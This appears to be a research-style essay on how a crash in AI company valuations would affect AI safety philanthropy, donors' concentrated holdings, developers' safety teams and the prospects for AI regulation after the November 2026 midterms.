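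Safety groups hope for far more money than they receive now. The next table shows three pools of AI wealth set aside for public benefit, and what would remain of each after an 80 per cent fall in value.

| Source | Basis | Value | After an 80 per cent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80 per cent of their shares, at the listing price | $112 billion | $22 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 per cent of the company, at $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $15 billion |
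| OpenAI Foundation | 26 per cent of the company | $130 billion | $26 billion |

The figure for the OpenAI Foundation comes from *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) and implies a $500 billion valuation for OpenAI. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought from investors in December, the foundation's stake would be worth $325 billion.

None of the three has promised a particular share to AI safety. Anthropic's example of a use for its fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. If the co-founders gave safety research 1 per cent of what they had left after an 80 per cent crash, it would still receive more than $220 million, or six grants the size of Redwood's. A crash would therefore shrink the expected increase in safety funding, but it might not leave safety groups with less money than they have today. The groups most at risk are those hiring and renting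 offices now because they expect money that has not arrived.

### Donors whose fortunes fall together

Todd argued in a 2024 article on AI shares that a crash would hit safety donors at the worst time. Many of them hold shares in AI companies, and other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall at the same time, so donors might lose half their capital. Todd used the price of options on Nvidia's shares to estimate a roughly 15 per cent chance that they would fall by more than half within a year.

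In October 2026 Austin Chen put similar questions to people at a strategy meeting on AI safety. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading developers are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI, which answered 10 per cent, but the person would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds safety work, both have a lot of money invested in AI.

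Anthropic's fund would magnify the swings. Its board may add another 2 per cent of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set baseline. If the baseline were the listing value, a 50 per cent rise would take the fund from $75 billion to about $158 billion, while a 50 per cent fall would cut it to $37.5 billion. The gifts would be worth less after a fall, but a shortage of cash would not stop Anthropic from making them, because giving away shares takes no cash. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes a non-cash expense in the accounts that Anthropic showed to investors.

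Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. If the share price collapsed before then, they could not protect the money they had meant to donate.

### What happened when FTX collapsed

Safety groups have lost a major donor before. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed the FTX Future Fund, a charity that opened in February 2022. Longterm Wiki's *coefficient giving* page puts the fund's grants at $132 million, only part of which went to AI safety. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid.

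Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments on AI and related risks while it assessed the effects of the loss. Ajeya Cotra, then on its staff, made emergency grants to people FTX had funded, according to the 80,000 Hours Podcast's *It's Crunch Time*. Open Philanthropy also had less money, because Moskovitz's fortune came from Meta, whose shares lost about 64 per cent of their value in 2022. The two donors had made their money in different industries, but both had less to give that year.

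Some grantees also had to worry about money they had already received, since FTX's creditors could try to recover it. The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that METR later split from, chose to return $1.25 million.

An AI crash would be less severe for safety funding than the FTX collapse. FTX's money vanished within days because of fraud, while shares that have lost 80 per cent of their value can still pay for grants. Creditors would also normally have no claim on shares that an honest donor had given away years earlier. Todd expected an AI crash to reduce safety groups' funding less than the FTX collapse did in 2023.

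Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal charity, told Pollard that effective altruists, who try to give where their money does the most good, have since learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. But a group with ten donors who all hold Anthropic shares is still exposed to a fall in Anthropic's share price, even though it is protected against one donor going bankrupt or changing their mind.

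### Did donors' wealth fall in November 2026?

The sell-off was a small test of Todd's argument. On 25 November, Nvidia's shares fell 3.8 per cent, Amazon's 3 per cent and Oracle's 5 per cent, while Anthropic's rose 1 per cent, Deutscher reports. A donor with Anthropic shares did better that day than one with shares in chip makers or cloud companies. But Anthropic had dropped below its $80 debut price only the day before, so the gain was a partial recovery.

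One day's trading is weak evidence, but there is a good reason for the prices to move apart. A glut of chips helps developers that rent them, because rents fall, and hurts the companies that make chips or rent them out. A fall in demand for AI would hurt all of them. So Anthropic shares might protect safety donors from a crash that began with an oversupply of data centres, but not from one that began with falling demand.

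On 30 November, ten days after the worst week of the sell-off ended, Coefficient Giving promised another $3.5 billion to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, bringing the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) explains that the funder is speeding up its giving partly because it expects much more money to arrive in the coming years.

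None of this money is for AI safety, and the promise would be harder to keep if the expected wealth did not appear. Coefficient Giving has also committed some of the future proceeds of its AI investments to mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). In a deep crash, safety research would have to compete with these earlier promises for the remaining money.

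### Should safety donors hold AI shares?

Todd gave a qualified yes. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and donors have more to spend when the danger is greatest. If AI stalls, they have less to spend, but the danger is further away. Investors call this mission hedging.

The argument depends on whether a dollar achieves more for safety in a boom than in a crash. Suppose a donor with $100 million can keep it in cash or buy AI shares that have a one-in-three chance of doubling and a two-in-three chance of halving. The shares are worth $100 million on average, the same as the cash, so they will do more good only if a dollar achieves more in the boom.

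A commenter on Chen's questions thought that money would matter much less after a crash, which is a reason for donors to hold AI shares. But chips and researchers would also be cheaper then, and every other donor with AI shares would be giving less, so the most promising projects might go without funding. A donor with other assets could fund them. The case for a donor to avoid AI shares therefore gets stronger as more safety donors own them.

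A reader of Todd's article raised a separate objection about conflicts of interest, arguing that donors who profit from AI companies will hesitate to support a halt to AI development. Stan has the same worry about independent research, and describes outside scrutiny of AI as "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

### Would developers cut safety teams first?

Technology companies have cut teams of this kind while cutting costs. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, when its new owner, Elon Musk, laid off about half the staff. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023 while it was cutting 10,000 jobs, the newsletter Platformer reported. Microsoft kept the office that sets its rules for responsible AI, and was also investing billions of dollars in OpenAI. Both teams worked mainly on harms such as bias, and neither company was then training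 the most advanced models, so these cases don't show that frontier developers would do the same.

The best-known case of safety research losing out at a frontier developer came during a boom. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised compute. If safety researchers lost out on chips when money was plentiful, they have reason to worry about a funding crash.

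A developer short of money would probably favour safety work that brings in revenue. Customers pay for models that resist attacks and follow instructions, while research on whether a future model might deceive its makers has no customers yet. Nortel similarly favoured products it already sold after the telecom bust.

Outsiders might not notice such a change, because developers publish little about how they divide their compute, and METR did not get to check this at Anthropic.

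The White House commitments give safety teams some protection even if developers' budgets fall. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor". Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

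A company that closed its safety team would break a public promise to a president whose government can grant or refuse permits and contracts. But it could keep that promise and still cut the team's staff and chips. The companies also pay their auditors. The fees would be tiny compared with a compute bill, but an auditor could still lose the contract to a more lenient firm.

### Would a crash make binding rules easier to pass?

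Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns for restrictions on AI, argued in the 2025 post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that a crash would be the best chance to restrict AI companies. Executives short of money would struggle to fight new rules, and journalists who had praised the companies would turn on them. Artists, parents, environmentalists and workers, who already have complaints about AI, could together win limits on compute, labor protections and legal liability for harmful products. Ellen urges funders to prepare by supporting a movement outside the AI safety community, which has little experience of building such coalitions.

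Past crashes have produced strict laws quickly. The telecom company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud in June 2002, and five weeks later President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which made executives personally certify their companies' accounts. Only three members of the House of Representatives voted against the final bill. But the law dealt with the harm that had angered people, which was investors' losses. An AI crash might likewise lead to rules on hidden debt and on suppliers who finance their own customers, but none on dangerous models.

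The link between money and lobbying is also weaker than Ellen suggests. A $100 million political campaign would cost about 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A developer could halve its research and still afford its lobbyists, though politicians might be less receptive to them. One reader of Ellen's post doubted that politicians would become less receptive, because richer companies would buy the failed ones and people would keep using AI.

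In his 2025 essay *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects a crash to make good AI rules harder to pass. Specialists in advanced AI earned politicians' trust by correctly predicting that it would progress faster than most people thought. After a crash, officials would look back on that advice and conclude that the specialists had exaggerated. Proposals to prevent catastrophes would suffer most, since they already lack natural support in either American party. Populists could then dismiss expert advice and pass whatever rules were popular.

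Todd shared the concern and thought it might take some years before anyone could pass new policy. Leicht advised people who had made bold forecasts to "go into hiding a little bit" until interest in the subject returns. That would leave the policy debate in the months after a crash to Ellen's coalition.

A third essay, *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, expects funders and journals to lose interest and talented young people to avoid the field. It recommends pointing to harm AI already does and working more closely with people who study AI ethics. But it assumes that a burst bubble would prove that language models were not leading to human-level AI. Leicht rejects that assumption because investors can lose money on a technology that still changes the world. The AI advances of 2026 support Leicht's view.

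Ellen agrees with the sceptics that people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash. They disagree about whether rules that come from anger about jobs, copyright and electricity bills would also make advanced AI safer. Limits on data centres might, because they would slow the growth of compute, but copyright rules would do much less.

### What politics looked like after the midterms

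Public concern about AI was rising before the worst of the sell-off. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how attention to the risk surged and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Technology shares were then close to their record high.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026). Transformer judged in "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026) that AI decided few races, but that campaign groups backed by the industry did badly and those favouring safety rules did well. The industry therefore lost political ground while it was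 still rich. Votes against data centres had added to the sell-off.

Falling share prices had not made AI seem less urgent by early December. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models, without overriding stricter state laws. In October, by contrast, a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was not sure it was better than no law.

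The change fits Ellen's prediction that developers would have less influence, but the election explains it at least as well. These weeks don't disprove Leicht's prediction, because AI was still advancing quickly, companies were still spending, and nobody could easily claim that the warnings had been hype. It would be properly tested only if spending collapsed or new models disappointed people.

Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, the proposal to place government evaluators inside AI companies, would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in the summer of 2027, they would start around the beginning of 2029. Many forecasters expect the most dangerous models to arrive before then, and a one-year crash would not delay them until the measures took effect.
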